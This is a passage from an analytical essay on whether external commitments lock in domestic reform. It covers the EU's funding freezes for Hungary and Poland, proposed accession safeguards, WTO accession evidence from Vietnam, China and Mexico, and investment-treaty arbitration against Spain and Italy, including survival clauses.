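The amount was large enough to matter. The €16.4 billion in the May agreement equals about 8 per cent of Hungary's annual output, or 2 per cent a year if spread over the four years from 2022. The economy shrank in 2023 and barely grew in the next two years. With less EU money, the government had to cut investment or borrow elsewhere, and in 2024 it took a €1 billion loan from Chinese banks. Magyar could promise to recover the withheld money, and he campaigned partly on closer ties with the EU, as the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* reported.

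But Hungary's growth figures don't directly show the effect of the freeze, because the country had other economic troubles. Annual inflation passed 25 per cent in January 2023, weeks after the Council suspended the cohesion funds. Uncertainty about EU money had already weakened the currency in 2022, which may have added to inflation, but expensive energy and the government's spending before the 2022 election also added to it. Germany, the main market for Hungarian exports, was also in recession in 2023 and 2024.

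The timing of Magyar's rise also points to other causes. Fidesz still led the polls throughout 2023, when the largest sums were frozen. In February 2024, two months after the €10.2 billion release, President Katalin Novák resigned over her pardon of a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. Magyar, until then a little-known Fidesz insider, broke publicly with the party the next day. His party won almost 30 per cent of the vote in the European elections that June, and by the end of the year most independent pollsters put it ahead of Fidesz. The economic damage may have built up slowly and made voters more willing to listen to him. This can't be ruled out, because the polls don't show how people would have voted if the money had come.

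The freeze may also have informed voters, because the EU's decision to withhold billions over corruption lent weight to what the Hungarian opposition had been saying for years. Orbán told voters that Brussels was punishing them for his policies on migration and gay rights, while Magyar said the real reason was corruption. If enough voters believed Orbán, the freeze could have helped him for a time.

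The timing in Poland fits the voter explanation poorly. Law and Justice polled at around 40 per cent until the autumn of 2020, when the Constitutional Tribunal banned almost all abortions. The party's support then fell to the low or mid-thirties, months before the EU began withholding recovery money, so the lost money cannot have caused that fall. It may have helped to keep support low, along with inflation that reached 18 per cent in 2023, the year the party won 35 per cent of the vote.

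Even a small effect on Hungarian voters could have had large consequences. A constitutional majority requires 133 of the 199 seats, and Tisza would have fallen short if it had won nine fewer. Magyar would then have been closer to Tusk's position, able to govern but unable to rewrite the constitution. The freeze might therefore have helped determine how much Magyar could repair, even if it did not decide the election.

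The remaining possibility is that the money only sped up repair after elections that were decided on other grounds. With the same new government but no money at stake, Hungary would probably have started the work anyway, because Magyar promised to restore checks and balances the day after his victory, before he had any agreement with Brussels. But parliament would have been much less likely to amend 100 laws by the end of August. The EU's list also included limits on the new government itself, such as a stronger Integrity Authority and binding opinions from the judges' council, which governments find easy to postpone once they hold power.

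This last explanation and the narrow concessions from the old governments have the best support. Poland shows how much the outcome depends on domestic politics. Both new governments wanted the money and largely shared the Commission's aims, but only Hungary's had the votes to meet the Commission's demands.

### Writing safeguards into the next accession treaties

Montenegro hopes to join the EU in 2028 and Albania by 2030. The EU can obtain promises during accession treaty negotiations that it could hardly obtain later, because every current member must approve the treaty and the candidate badly wants to sign it. In November 2025, the Commission said that future accession treaties should contain stronger safeguards against backsliding.

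Under the safeguards Marović and Barbullushi propose, the treaty would provide for regular assessment after a country joins and attach consequences to a poor result. New members would gain access to some funds and policies as they performed well, and lose some of that access if their performance worsened. To limit the scope of disputes, the safeguards would cover only a small core of issues, chiefly whether courts and similar institutions are independent and how they perform in practice. Objective criteria and a qualified majority would trigger the penalties, so a single friendly government could not block them.

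One precedent is Croatia's accession treaty, which provided for monitoring between signature and entry and allowed the Commission to recommend a delay if it found serious problems. Marović and Barbullushi credit the threat of delay with late reforms to Croatia's judicial cooperation and its oversight of corruption. Another precedent is the Growth Plan that the EU launched for the Western Balkans in 2023, which pays governments for specific reforms. That scheme ends in 2027, before Montenegro expects to join, so it offers no protection after accession.

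The proposal would fix the voting rule that made Article 7 ineffective, but it would do less to make other governments willing to use the penalties. The EU never invoked the safeguard clauses it wrote for Bulgaria and Romania, and majority voting on Hungary's EU money did not prevent bargaining over Ukraine.

Time limits are an even bigger problem. The Bulgarian and Romanian clauses expired after three years. Hungary's decline began about six years after it joined, Poland's about eleven and Slovakia's about nineteen, so a clause of that length would have missed all three. A safeguard lasting decades might catch such a decline, but it would also hold Montenegro to conditions that Hungary and Slovakia never accepted. Marović and Barbullushi want new members to have full political equality and reject any permanent second class of membership.

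The EU could avoid this by placing the same conditions on funding for old and new members. The Commission has proposed doing so in the long-term budget that starts in 2028, by making payments under the national spending plans depend on respect for the rule of law. Governments are negotiating that budget, and it needs the consent of every current government, including any that expects to lose money under it.

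## Whether trade agreements caused the reforms credited to them

Countries that join trade agreements often open their markets and grow faster afterwards, but governments already determined to reform are also more likely to sign, so this doesn't prove that the agreements held the reforms in place. Two kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations. One comes from comparing countries that had to promise far more than others to join the same organisation. The other is whether governments kept their promises when later economic crises gave them a strong reason to break them.

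### How a WTO commitment binds

A country that joins the WTO accepts a maximum tariff, called a bound rate, for each product it lists. *WTO Accession and the Political Economy of State-Owned Enterprise Reform in Vietnam* (Vũ 2014) reports that Vietnam, which joined in January 2007, bound all 10,600 of its tariff lines. Its textile tariffs had averaged 37.3 per cent the year before, and the new ceiling was 13.7 per cent, so it had to cut them sharply. On oil and gas it charged 3.6 per cent under a ceiling of 36.8 per cent, so it could have raised the tariff tenfold without breaking its commitment. Even a high ceiling can be useful to exporters because, as Dengler and Hoekman (2018) point out in *The WTO Government Procurement Agreement as a Commitment Device*, it limits how bad their access to the market can become.

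Suppose another WTO member thinks Vietnam is paying a forbidden subsidy. The complainant must first ask for talks. If these fail, it can have a panel of experts rule on the complaint, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, object. If Vietnam keeps paying the subsidy after the deadline, the members authorise the complainant to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on Vietnamese shoes, again unless all of them object. Nobody compensates the complainant for trade lost during the case, so a government can break a promise for several years and avoid a penalty by stopping just before retaliation begins.

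The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body even though it cannot hear the appeal. This keeps the ruling from taking effect and rules out authorised retaliation. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case against the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States and India have not joined. An injured partner can still retaliate without permission, so in the inequality G > D + pL, the probability p now depends more on how strong and how angry that partner is.

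### Countries that negotiated hard and countries that did not

Tang and Wei (2008) made the most thorough attempt to measure the effects of accession, studying a period when enforcement still worked. In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, they took developing countries that joined the WTO or its predecessor between 1990 and 2001 and compared each one's growth before and after entry with growth in developing countries that did not join at that time.

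The main comparison relies on an old rule that let former colonies join without promising reforms if their former ruler sponsored them. Eighteen countries used it between 1990 and 1994. Another 25 had to negotiate with existing members, any of which could block their entry, and the talks took about five years on average. A country's eligibility for the easy route depended on its colonial history, whatever its government thought about reform. Algeria and Cambodia were the only countries that qualified but did not use it, because they were reluctant to ask France for sponsorship.

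The table compares the first years of membership with the eight years before entry. Some countries lack data.

| | Negotiated entry | Easy entry |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that grew faster after joining | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Countries that invested a larger share of output | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Rise in the investment share by the third year | About 18 per cent | About 3 per cent, not significant |

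An 18 per cent rise in the investment share would take a country from investing 20 per cent of its output to 23.6 per cent. Across all 43 countries, growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher than before by the year preceding entry, and it stayed high for the next four years. Almost all of this increase came from the countries that had negotiated. Their faster growth lasted about five years, and Tang and Wei estimate that it left their economies permanently 20 per cent larger. Countries that joined before 1990, when developing countries faced few demands, showed no significant gain.

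The estimate of 20 per cent implies roughly three extra percentage points of growth a year for six years, which seems too much for lower tariffs alone. The accession terms covered much more than tariffs, including state monopolies, price controls and the publication of new rules. But 14 of the 25 countries that negotiated were moving from central planning to a market economy, and most of those 14 were recovering from a collapse in output after their communist regimes fell. Tang and Wei reply that entry came, on average, almost nine years after the change of regime, which is rather late for a simple rebound. The 11 countries that had no such transition also grew significantly faster, though only for about two years. Many of the 14 had also signed agreements with the EU, and Tang and Wei could not separate the effects of those agreements from those of joining the WTO.

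The study tests in several ways whether reforming governments simply chose to join. If they did, growth should rise when a government applies, since applying reveals its intentions. Growth did rise two to four years after the application and then faded, but it rose again around the date of entry. Other countries largely decide that date, whereas the government itself chooses when to apply. China, for example, had to wait for Mexico, the last member to reach a bilateral deal with it.

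Tang and Wei also used a statistical correction devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated how likely each country was to be a member in a given year, using factors including its income, trade and political ties with the United States. They then tested whether the unexplained part of membership, which might include a government's zeal for reform, also predicted growth, and found no significant sign that it did. Before entry, growth in the countries that joined had also followed much the same pattern as growth elsewhere, after adjusting for income and lasting differences between countries.

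These tests make it unlikely that selection explains the whole result. But they can't rule out the possibility that a government became more committed to reform during the negotiations, perhaps because a new finance minister took office, and then both concluded the talks and deregulated the economy.

Tang and Wei counted the specific promises in the accession reports of the 15 countries that joined after 1995. The median was 27, while China made 147, so many that they left it out of the main estimates. Countries that made more promises tended to grow faster, and the link was stronger where the World Bank rated regulation and the rule of law as poor. Among the better-governed countries, Jordan and Lithuania made the most promises but improved less than Latvia, Panama and Estonia, which made the fewest. Tang and Wei conclude that outside commitments can partly substitute for good government.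 This fits the commitment problem well, since investors have most reason to doubt the promises of a badly governed state. But the conclusion rests on only nine badly governed countries, and the count treats a promise to publish regulations the same as a promise to end a state monopoly.

The study also measures growth and investment without checking whether governments kept the reforms, which matters a great deal for external anchors. Tang and Wei looked for a record of which promises each country had honoured, but WTO staff convinced them that the WTO's own reviews could not serve as one. Investment can rise because investors believe a promise, as in Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's model, but the government may still break it later.

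### How accession helped Vietnam's state firms expand

Vietnam joined too late to be in that sample. Reformers in Hanoi hoped that membership would discipline inefficient state-owned firms, and the terms seemed to suit that aim. Vietnam promised to end prohibited subsidies, let state firms make their own commercial decisions and open banking to foreigners. It wrote or amended about 500 laws and regulations, including a competition law and a single law for private and state companies.

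Using national and company data and interviews with 40 senior politicians, officials, analysts and managers of state firms, Vũ found that accession had helped state firms expand. Most of the leadership wanted the state sector to keep its leading role and feared that multinationals would take over its markets. Tariffs and open discrimination would have broken the accession terms, so the government instead merged large state corporations into conglomerates called state economic groups. There were eight by the day Vietnam joined and 13 by mid-2011. Less than a month after entry, a Communist Party resolution on membership called for more of these groups so that state firms could compete.

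Prime Minister Phan Van Khai had treated the groups as an experiment. Nguyen Tan Dung, who succeeded him six months before accession, made them central to his development policy and put them under his direct control. According to Vũ, fear of foreign competition helped persuade even some reformers to agree.

The groups then weakened the rules meant to constrain them. The competition law banned mergers that would create a market share above 50 per cent, but the prime minister, who was himself creating the groups, could exempt any merger that served the country's development. Foreign banks were supposed to make it harder for weak state firms to get credit, but the groups bought banks of their own, and by 2012 state groups and corporations had stakes in 15 of the country's 34 joint-stock banks. A limit on lending to a bank's owners was easy to avoid, because two groups could each borrow from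 the other's bank. Such a loan acts as a subsidy but is hard for a foreign government to find, let alone challenge at the WTO. In 2012, bad loans made up around 15 to 20 per cent of all domestic credit, and state firms owed about 70 per cent of them.

Much of this was hollow compliance, since the new laws stayed in force while the groups escaped their effects. Vũ argues that the damage went further, because fear of the agreement was used to justify reversing the reform it was meant to protect. He says accession was neither the only cause nor the decisive one. Party ideology, the poor results of state firms and the new prime minister's ambition also favoured the groups, and the party had approved the idea of such groups years before accession. The first industries it chose were oil and gas, post and telecommunications, construction and electricity, which faced little competition from imports.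 This suggests that foreign competition was partly a pretext. The groups might well have grown without the WTO, though probably more slowly.

*Globalization and state capitalism* (2019) found that WTO entry was associated with a substantial rise in productivity among Vietnam's private firms but not among its state-owned ones. It estimated that the overall gain would have been about 40 per cent larger without state firms. A study of national growth alone could therefore make Vietnam look like a success. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *International Economic Integration as Leverage for Reform?* concluded that outside commitments have much less impact without a domestic coalition to support them, which is similar to what the research on gender equality offices found for the EU.

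### Mexico's tariffs in the crisis of 1995

Mexico began cutting its trade barriers on its own after 1985, as the Congressional Research Service (1996) notes. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect only in 1994, so it cannot have caused that opening. NAFTA might still have protected the opening, and a currency crisis tested that within a year. In December 1994 investors sold their Mexican assets and the peso lost half its value against the dollar. Neely's *The Giant Sucking Sound* puts inflation in 1995 at 50 per cent and the fall in output at 4 per cent. Brookings' *NAFTA Setting the Record Straight* puts the fall in output at 7 per cent and the fall in real wages at 22 per cent.

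Mexico responded to its 1982 crisis by requiring licences for practically all imports. In a similar crisis in 1995, it raised tariffs on about 500 products, mainly clothing, footwear and leather goods, from 20 per cent or less to 35 per cent, but only for countries with which it had no trade agreement. Tariffs on the same products from the United States and Canada continued to fall on NAFTA's timetable.

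Comparing Mexico's treatment of American and Korean goods holds a great deal constant, because the same ministers were making decisions about the same products in the same crisis. If they had spared American goods from tariff increases simply because they believed in open markets, they would have spared Korean goods too. The WTO also seems to have had an effect, though a weaker one, since it allowed some increases that NAFTA ruled out. Mexico's WTO commitments capped tariffs on most industrial goods at 35 per cent, and the government went up to that limit and stopped.

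But the two sets of partners also differed in ways unrelated to the treaty. The United States was lending Mexico up to $20 billion to get through the crisis and bought more than four-fifths of its exports, so it would have had other ways to punish a tariff increase. Mexican factories also depended on American parts. And Mexico's shoe and clothing makers mostly feared Asian competitors, whose goods the government was already treating more strictly. In September 1994, three months before the crisis, it began to require an extra certificate of origin for imported shoes and clothing to stop Chinese products from evading anti-dumping duties. It exempted NAFTA goods, according to the US trade representative's office.

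Mexico's case gives good reason to think that NAFTA held the country's tariffs down, but it cannot show how much of the restraint came from the legal text and how much from dependence on one very large neighbour. Brookings reports that American sales to Mexico fell much less in 1995 than Japanese or European sales did, which fits either explanation.

Mexico did much the same thing thirty years later. From January 2026 it raised tariffs to as much as 50 per cent on more than 1,400 products from countries with which it had no trade agreement, including China. This time there was no financial crisis, and the US government wanted Mexico to keep Chinese goods out.

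### Government purchases after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 allows a similar test across many countries. In a recession, ministers face pressure to spend public money on local firms. Members of the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement have promised not to discriminate against one another's firms when awarding large contracts. The agreement is optional, and by 2018 it covered 47 WTO members, 28 of them in the EU.

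Dengler and Hoekman estimated the imported share of government consumption in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. The share was rising among both members and non-members of the agreement before the crisis, and fell for both groups in 2009. It then recovered and stayed high among members, but began to decline again among non-members after 2010. Relative to non-members, members' import share was about 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher after 2008, depending on which other factors the calculation took into account. That is a sizeable difference given an average share of only around 7 per cent.

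Earlier studies had mostly found that the agreement did not make governments buy more from abroad. The two findings are compatible, because an agreement may keep a market from closing even if it does little to open it.

Dengler and Hoekman repeated the test on private consumption, which the agreement does not cover, to check that they were not just measuring a general difference between rich and poor countries. At first they found an even larger effect, but it stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for each country's other trade agreements. They treat this as support for their interpretation. However, with all the adjustments, the estimates are about 1.1 points for private consumption and 1.5 points for government consumption, and both are imprecise. The check therefore only weakly supports the idea that the procurement agreement itself made the difference.

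The data add to this doubt because few countries record what their governments import, so the figures are partly inferred from each country's total imports. More than half the agreement's members also follow EU procurement law, which is stricter than the agreement. Dengler and Hoekman say their results cannot be read as strictly causal.

### China's accession from both sides

China applied to join the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and entered the WTO in December 2001. *China, the WTO, and the limits of autonomous opening up* (Tu 2026) describes how reformers used the long negotiation. Every reform hurt some ministry or industry, and bargaining with each was slow. Accession gave the leadership a simple reply: "These are WTO rules, and China must comply with them." The average tariff fell from around 17 per cent before entry to 10 per cent afterwards. According to Vũ, Premier Zhu Rongji, who expected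 the toughest resistance from inside the state, deliberately wrote changes to state-owned firms into the accession terms. Vietnam's conservatives, however, used the WTO to justify protecting such firms.

Tu, who directs a Chinese institute for WTO studies, also offers a rough comparison with reform without outside pressure. In recent years China has promised to open up on its own initiative. Tu says officials in its pilot free trade zones have worked hard but achieved limited results, partly because they have no outside rules to measure themselves against. This supports the view that accession made a difference, although China's leaders may simply want less reform now than they did in 2001. Eckhardt and Wang (2021), in *China's new generation trade agreements*, found that China signed more demanding agreements after joining partly because it wanted to lock in domestic reform.

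Formal enforcement worked in some cases. In 2004 the United States complained that China gave tax rebates to its own chipmakers, in breach of its accession terms, and China agreed to stop. In 2014 China also lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, and it removed them the following year.

Critics respond that China often complied with rulings only after they had stopped mattering. In 2012 a WTO panel found that China was unlawfully discriminating against foreign bank card companies. China first licensed an American one to process domestic payments in 2020, when UnionPay and Chinese mobile payment firms already dominated the market. This is close to hollow compliance, since the market was open in law when foreign firms had little business left to win. The US trade representative's office told Congress in January 2018 that the terms of China's WTO entry had failed to secure an open,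 market-oriented trade regime. Its main complaint was about subsidies and state direction of companies, which are as hard to prove in China as in Vietnam.

China has reintroduced some of the restrictions it removed, in another form. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security.

Both sides can be right about different reforms. Tariffs are public and easy to check, and China's stayed low for most partners long after Zhu Rongji retired. The promise that state firms would act commercially is much harder to check from outside, and China kept it less well once leaders who cared less about it took over. WTO accession seems to have helped Chinese reformers make the changes they already wanted, faster and more completely. It did little to restrain successors who wanted something else, except where a breach was easy to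 see.

### When the stronger partner breaks the agreement

Since 2025 the United States has imposed tariffs on countries to which it had promised free trade. In March 2025 it placed a 25 per cent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico, despite the agreement President Trump had signed with them, which replaced NAFTA in 2020. It later imposed general tariffs of 15 per cent on South Korea and 10 per cent on Australia, which also had free trade agreements with the United States.

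Canada and Mexico could do little about it. Canada retaliated but withdrew most of its counter-tariffs within six months, and Mexico did not retaliate. Both sell most of their exports to the United States, so a trade war would hurt them far more than it would hurt the United States. A WTO ruling would not have helped much, since the United States could have stalled it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which it had disabled. For a powerful state, p and L are both small, and the agreement restrains it mainly through the harm that breaking it does at home.

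Those costs had some effect. Within days Washington exempted Canadian and Mexican goods that met the agreement's rules of origin, after warnings from American carmakers that depend on parts from both countries. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. American importers and several states had brought the case under American law. The administration then used other laws to impose new tariffs.

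This also weakens the anchor for the smaller partner. A Mexican government keeps a difficult reform partly because reversing it would put its access to the American market at risk. If the United States has already taken away some of that access, Mexico has less to lose. In the invented example with G = 10, D = 4 and p = 0.8, the reform survives as long as the loss L is greater than 7.5. L began at 12, so reversal becomes worthwhile once the larger partner's tariffs have removed a little more than a third of it.

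A government may also start to treat its reforms as concessions to bargain with. Tu warns that if China opens its markets unilaterally, it will have too few concessions left to offer when other countries raise their barriers and demand something in return for lowering them. A smaller country that follows the same reasoning would hold back reforms it wants so that it can offer them the next time its stronger partner threatens a tariff.

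## The cost of reversing policy under investment treaties, and how states leave them

When the United States broke its trade agreements, the Canadian and Mexican governments had to decide whether to retaliate, and both had reasons to hold back. Under an investment treaty, the investor decides whether to bring a claim, and an investor has lost money and doesn't have to worry about diplomatic relations. This should make a penalty more likely. Spain's cuts to renewable energy payments show how large the penalty can become and how long a government can avoid paying it.

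### One claim against Spain, from the cut to the payment

In 2007 Spain offered the owners of new solar and wind plants a guaranteed price for their electricity, well above the market rate. Investors built far more solar plants than the government had planned for, and the bill kept growing after the financial crisis. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) recounts that Spain revised the scheme between 2010 and 2014 and withdrew the guaranteed prices. Foreign owners then brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy. Western European governments had negotiated the treaty in the early 1990s largely to protect their companies in the former Soviet bloc.

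One claimant was JGC, a Japanese engineering company with a stake in Spanish solar plants. In 2015 it took its case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. The arbitrators decide whether the state broke the treaty, for instance by treating the investor unfairly, and how much the investor lost. In practice they award money and leave the new law in force. In 2021 the tribunal awarded JGC €23.5 million plus interest.

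Spain then asked for the award to be annulled. A new three-member committee can annul an ICSID award for a few serious faults, such as an improperly formed tribunal or a failure to give reasons, but it cannot correct an ordinary mistake of law. Spain's request failed, but Spain still did not pay. Blasket Renewable Investments, an American fund, acquired JGC's rights and obtained a judgment from a federal court in Washington. To collect the money, it then had to find Spanish property to seize.

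Spain paid €32 million in June 2025. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that acted for Blasket, described this as the first time Spain had paid a judgment enforcing an arbitration award. Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review spain* (2026) calls the payment voluntary and a sign of "a meaningful shift". That overstates Spain's willingness to pay, because according to Chambers the money came from a sum deposited in Belgium in July 2024 after a seizure. The payment came about twelve years after Spain abolished the guaranteed prices, and interest had added more than a third to the original award.

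Other claims have taken longer. German solar investors objected to measures that began in 2010. The tribunal ruled on Spain's liability in September 2024 and issued its award a year later, according to italaw's *DCM Energy v. Spain, Award* (2025). The investors were in an American court by January 2026.

### What the cuts have cost Spain so far

By October 2026 Spain had left 27 awards unpaid, worth about €1.75 billion, according to figures from the affected companies in Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). A month earlier Sánchez de la Cruz had counted 25 in *Vergüenza internacional* (2026). With JGC's award, investors have won at least 28 cases, though Spain has also won some. Interest and legal costs bring the unpaid total to more than €2.3 billion, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to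 air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026). The €32 million Spain has paid is about 1.4 per cent of what it has owed.

Spain has a legal reason for not paying most of the others. The European Commission regards payment to EU investors as illegal state aid, in effect a continuation of the old subsidy. This objection did not apply to JGC, which was Japanese. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that investors from one member state may not bring this kind of arbitration against another member state, and courts inside the EU have mostly followed that ruling. A Swedish appeal court declared one award against Spain invalid, Chambers reports. In October 2026 a Belgian court cancelled an order that Spain pay investors almost €76 million, according to LB.ua's *Іспанія перемогла у суді міжнародних інвесторів у справі про скасовані субсидії* (2026).

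Spain usually loses in courts outside the EU. Australia's Federal Court ordered it to pay more than €469 million on four awards. Spain also lost in Singapore over the largest of these awards, which it owes to subsidiaries of the American company NextEra. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) counted 13 American judgments against Spain by October 2026, and Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable debt at about €935 million. In June the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal in one of these cases. This left the lower court's decision in place without ruling on Spain's arguments, although Romania Insider's *Washington Verdict* presents it as a ruling against them.

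Creditors who win a judgment against Spain still have to collect the money. They have obtained a charge over a Spanish state school in London, and in June 2026 Blasket demanded documents from Adidas and Hilton about their dealings with Spain's World Cup team. In August a judge in Washington allowed two investors to pursue Spanish assets elsewhere in the United States for a $156.6 million award (Simson 2026, *Spain Loses Bid For Stay In $156M Award Suit*). Appeals over other awards were still pending in the federal appeals court there in November (Hanson 2026, *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain*).

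Spain cut the payments despite the treaty and has not restored them despite the awards. When the government announced its main reform in July 2013, it expected to take about €2.7 billion a year from electricity companies, including renewable producers. The entire unpaid debt, including more than a decade of interest and costs, is less than that annual amount. In the inequality G > D + pL, Spain received the gain G every year, while the loss L came late and Spain has so far avoided most of it.

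L was also small because it covered only some of the people who lost money. Spanish owners of solar panels had relied on the same promise, but the treaty protects only foreign investors. Spanish owners who sued in Spain's courts lost virtually every case (Silván and Manzanedo 2025, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*). An investment treaty is therefore a weak anchor for a policy whose beneficiaries are mostly domestic, unless foreigners own a large share of what the policy created.

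### Whether governments knew what they were signing

A government can deliberately bind its successors with a treaty only if it understands the treaty. In *Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance*, Poulsen (2011) used archives, statistics and more than 100 interviews to study why developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties, which cover investors from two countries. He found that a few had weighed the costs and benefits carefully. Many saw the treaties as tokens of goodwill, and officials typically did not learn that investors could enforce them until the first claim arrived.

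In October 2001 ICSID informed Pakistan that SGS, a Swiss inspection company, was using a treaty between Pakistan and Switzerland to claim more than $110 million over a cancelled contract. Pakistan's law secretary telephoned the attorney general, Makhdoom Ali Khan. Khan was an expert in international law but had never heard of such treaties, even though Pakistan had signed the world's first bilateral investment treaty, with Germany, in 1959. He looked them up on Google. He found no record in any ministry that Pakistan had negotiated the Swiss treaty, and no sign that parliament had discussed it.

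Arbitration awards could be very large for a small state. One against the Czech Republic came to more than $350 million with interest, as much as the government's entire health budget. In Poulsen's data, developing countries signed far fewer treaties after an investor first brought a claim against them. They reacted less to claims against their neighbours, as one would expect if few officials were paying attention.

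This seriously weakens the idea that the treaties were credible commitments, because a treaty cannot deter ministers who do not know that anyone can enforce it. It will still cost them money after they reverse a policy, but that is too late to change their decision.

Blake's findings, however, suggest that governments were not acting in complete ignorance, since those that expected to stay in power were more likely to keep some flexibility in their treaties. Part of the answer may be that the stronger partner largely decided the terms, and the country that most needed the commitment signed a treaty drafted by the other side. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, examined how long 2,536 investment treaties bind the countries that sign them. They argue that countries sending investment abroad usually shape the terms, and that the democracies among them want to keep an exit for themselves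 but hold an unreliable partner for longer. By their main estimates, a fully democratic exporter's treaty lasts two to three years longer with a fully autocratic partner than with a fully democratic one. Autocratic exporters make no such distinction.

### Whether investors noticed

Host governments accepted these risks because they hoped for more foreign investment, and early studies suggested that they got it. Neumayer and Spess reported that a developing country could nearly double its share of foreign investment by signing many treaties. Salacuse and Sullivan estimated that a treaty with the United States brought in an extra $1 billion a year.

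Yackee (2008), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law*, pointed out that such studies had treated all treaties alike, although some do not let investors start arbitration. If credible enforcement attracts investors, the treaties with arbitration should attract the most investment. He collected almost 1,000 treaties between the 18 largest sources of foreign investment and other countries, in force at some time up to 2002, and classified them by the strength of their arbitration provisions. Even the strong treaties had no clear association with greater investment.

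He suggests that many executives did not know about the treaties. In a small survey from 1976, only 16 per cent were familiar with ICSID, and 4 per cent thought it gave adequate protection. Companies in the riskiest industries could also write arbitration into their own contracts with the state, as mining and infrastructure firms often did. And investors can predict very little about what a tribunal will decide from treaty terms such as "fair and equitable treatment".

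Yackee's data end before most of the large awards, so investors might have become more aware since. Later research has not changed the conclusions much. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki combined more than 70 studies and found an average effect on investment so small that they considered it zero, though that average could conceal benefits for particular countries or industries. One plausible reason for the sharp contrast with Tang and Wei's results for the WTO is that WTO applicants had to change their laws before they joined, whereas an investment treaty only promises compensation if the state breaches it.

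If investors did not respond to the treaties, many governments took on obligations without gaining the credibility they wanted. The treaties can still make reversing policy expensive, because a company's lawyers can invoke a treaty that the company didn't know about when it invested.

### Italy left and still faced a claim

Most investment treaties contain a survival clause, which protects existing investments after the treaty ends, usually for five to 20 years (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, *Breaking Free*, 2024). Ecuador's treaty with the United States ended in 2018, but American investors can bring claims under it until 2028, though only for investments made before it ended.

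The Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy's withdrawal took effect in January 2016, so existing investors kept their rights until 2036. One of them was Rockhopper, a British oil company that had bought the rights to the Ombrina Mare field, off the Adriatic coast. After local protests, the Italian parliament restored a ban on drilling within 12 nautical miles of the shore, and early in 2016 the government refused Rockhopper permission to produce oil. The company started arbitration in 2017, more than a year after Italy had left the treaty. In August 2022 the tribunal awarded it €190 million plus interest.

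Italy kept the ban and applied for annulment. In June 2025 a committee annulled the whole award because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy, so the tribunal had not been properly formed. The committee did not decide whether Italy had to compensate Rockhopper. The rules allow an investor to start again before a new tribunal, and Rockhopper said it would, so ten years after refusing the permit Italy could not be sure what the refusal would cost.

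Spain left the same treaty in April 2025. Its exit does not affect awards or pending cases, and the survival clause runs until 2045.

### Exit terms and the decision to leave

The survival clause accounts for only part of the time a treaty binds a state. Huikuri and Shim calculate the total by adding the treaty's initial term, the required notice period and the length of the survival clause. A treaty with an initial term of ten years, one year's notice and a ten-year survival clause binds a government for 21 years, even if it changes its mind the day after ratification. In their sample, the total ranges from six months to 51 years.

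About 3 per cent of the treaties allow a state to leave at any time, and 49 per cent allow it at any time after the initial term. Another 35 per cent can be ended only during a set window. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union, a state that misses the 12-month window is bound for another 20 years, so a reforming minister who takes office just after it closes may never be able to end the treaty.

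Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral exits from bilateral investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, including 75 by India, 25 by Ecuador and 21 by Indonesia. Huikuri (2021), in *Withdrawing from International Regimes*, argues that costly claims give a government a reason to leave, but that it leaves only if it has alternatives, such as other economic treaties or domestic laws that reassure investors. Her interviews in Ecuador and Indonesia support this argument, which helps explain why many governments that have lost large claims keep their treaties.

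In *Strategized Exit*, a working paper on 473 treaties, Wu (2024) found that governments were more likely to leave a treaty unilaterally if it had a long survival clause, even though such a clause means that leaving brings little immediate relief. One party had ended 160 of the treaties alone. In the simplest model, ten extra years of survival multiply the odds of a unilateral exit by about 2.4. Wu thinks governments use exit to bargain. New investors lose protection at once, so their home government has a reason to negotiate a replacement, and existing investors do not panic because the clause still covers them. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, although Singapore was its largest foreign investor, and the two countries signed a new one in 2018.

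The finding should be treated with caution because its regressions rest on about 200 observations and compare unilateral exit with other ways of ending or replacing a treaty. They may show how governments choose to leave a treaty without showing whether a long survival clause deters them from leaving. In a redraft finished six weeks later, Wu drops clause length from the main regressions and tests instead whether a country's rise in the World Bank's ranking of business conditions makes unilateral exit more likely. Wu reports that this effect is strongest where the survival clause is short. Indonesia's case fits both versions. At most, Wu's work gives a reason to doubt that longer clauses make treaties last longer.

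### When both sides want to end the treaty

A survival clause protects investors against a government that leaves a treaty on its own. It protects them much less if both governments want the treaty to end, because the states that made a treaty can also change it. Mehranvar and colleagues describe two methods. The governments can amend the treaty to delete the survival clause and then end it, as the Czech Republic did with several EU partners, or they can cancel the clause and the treaty at the same time.

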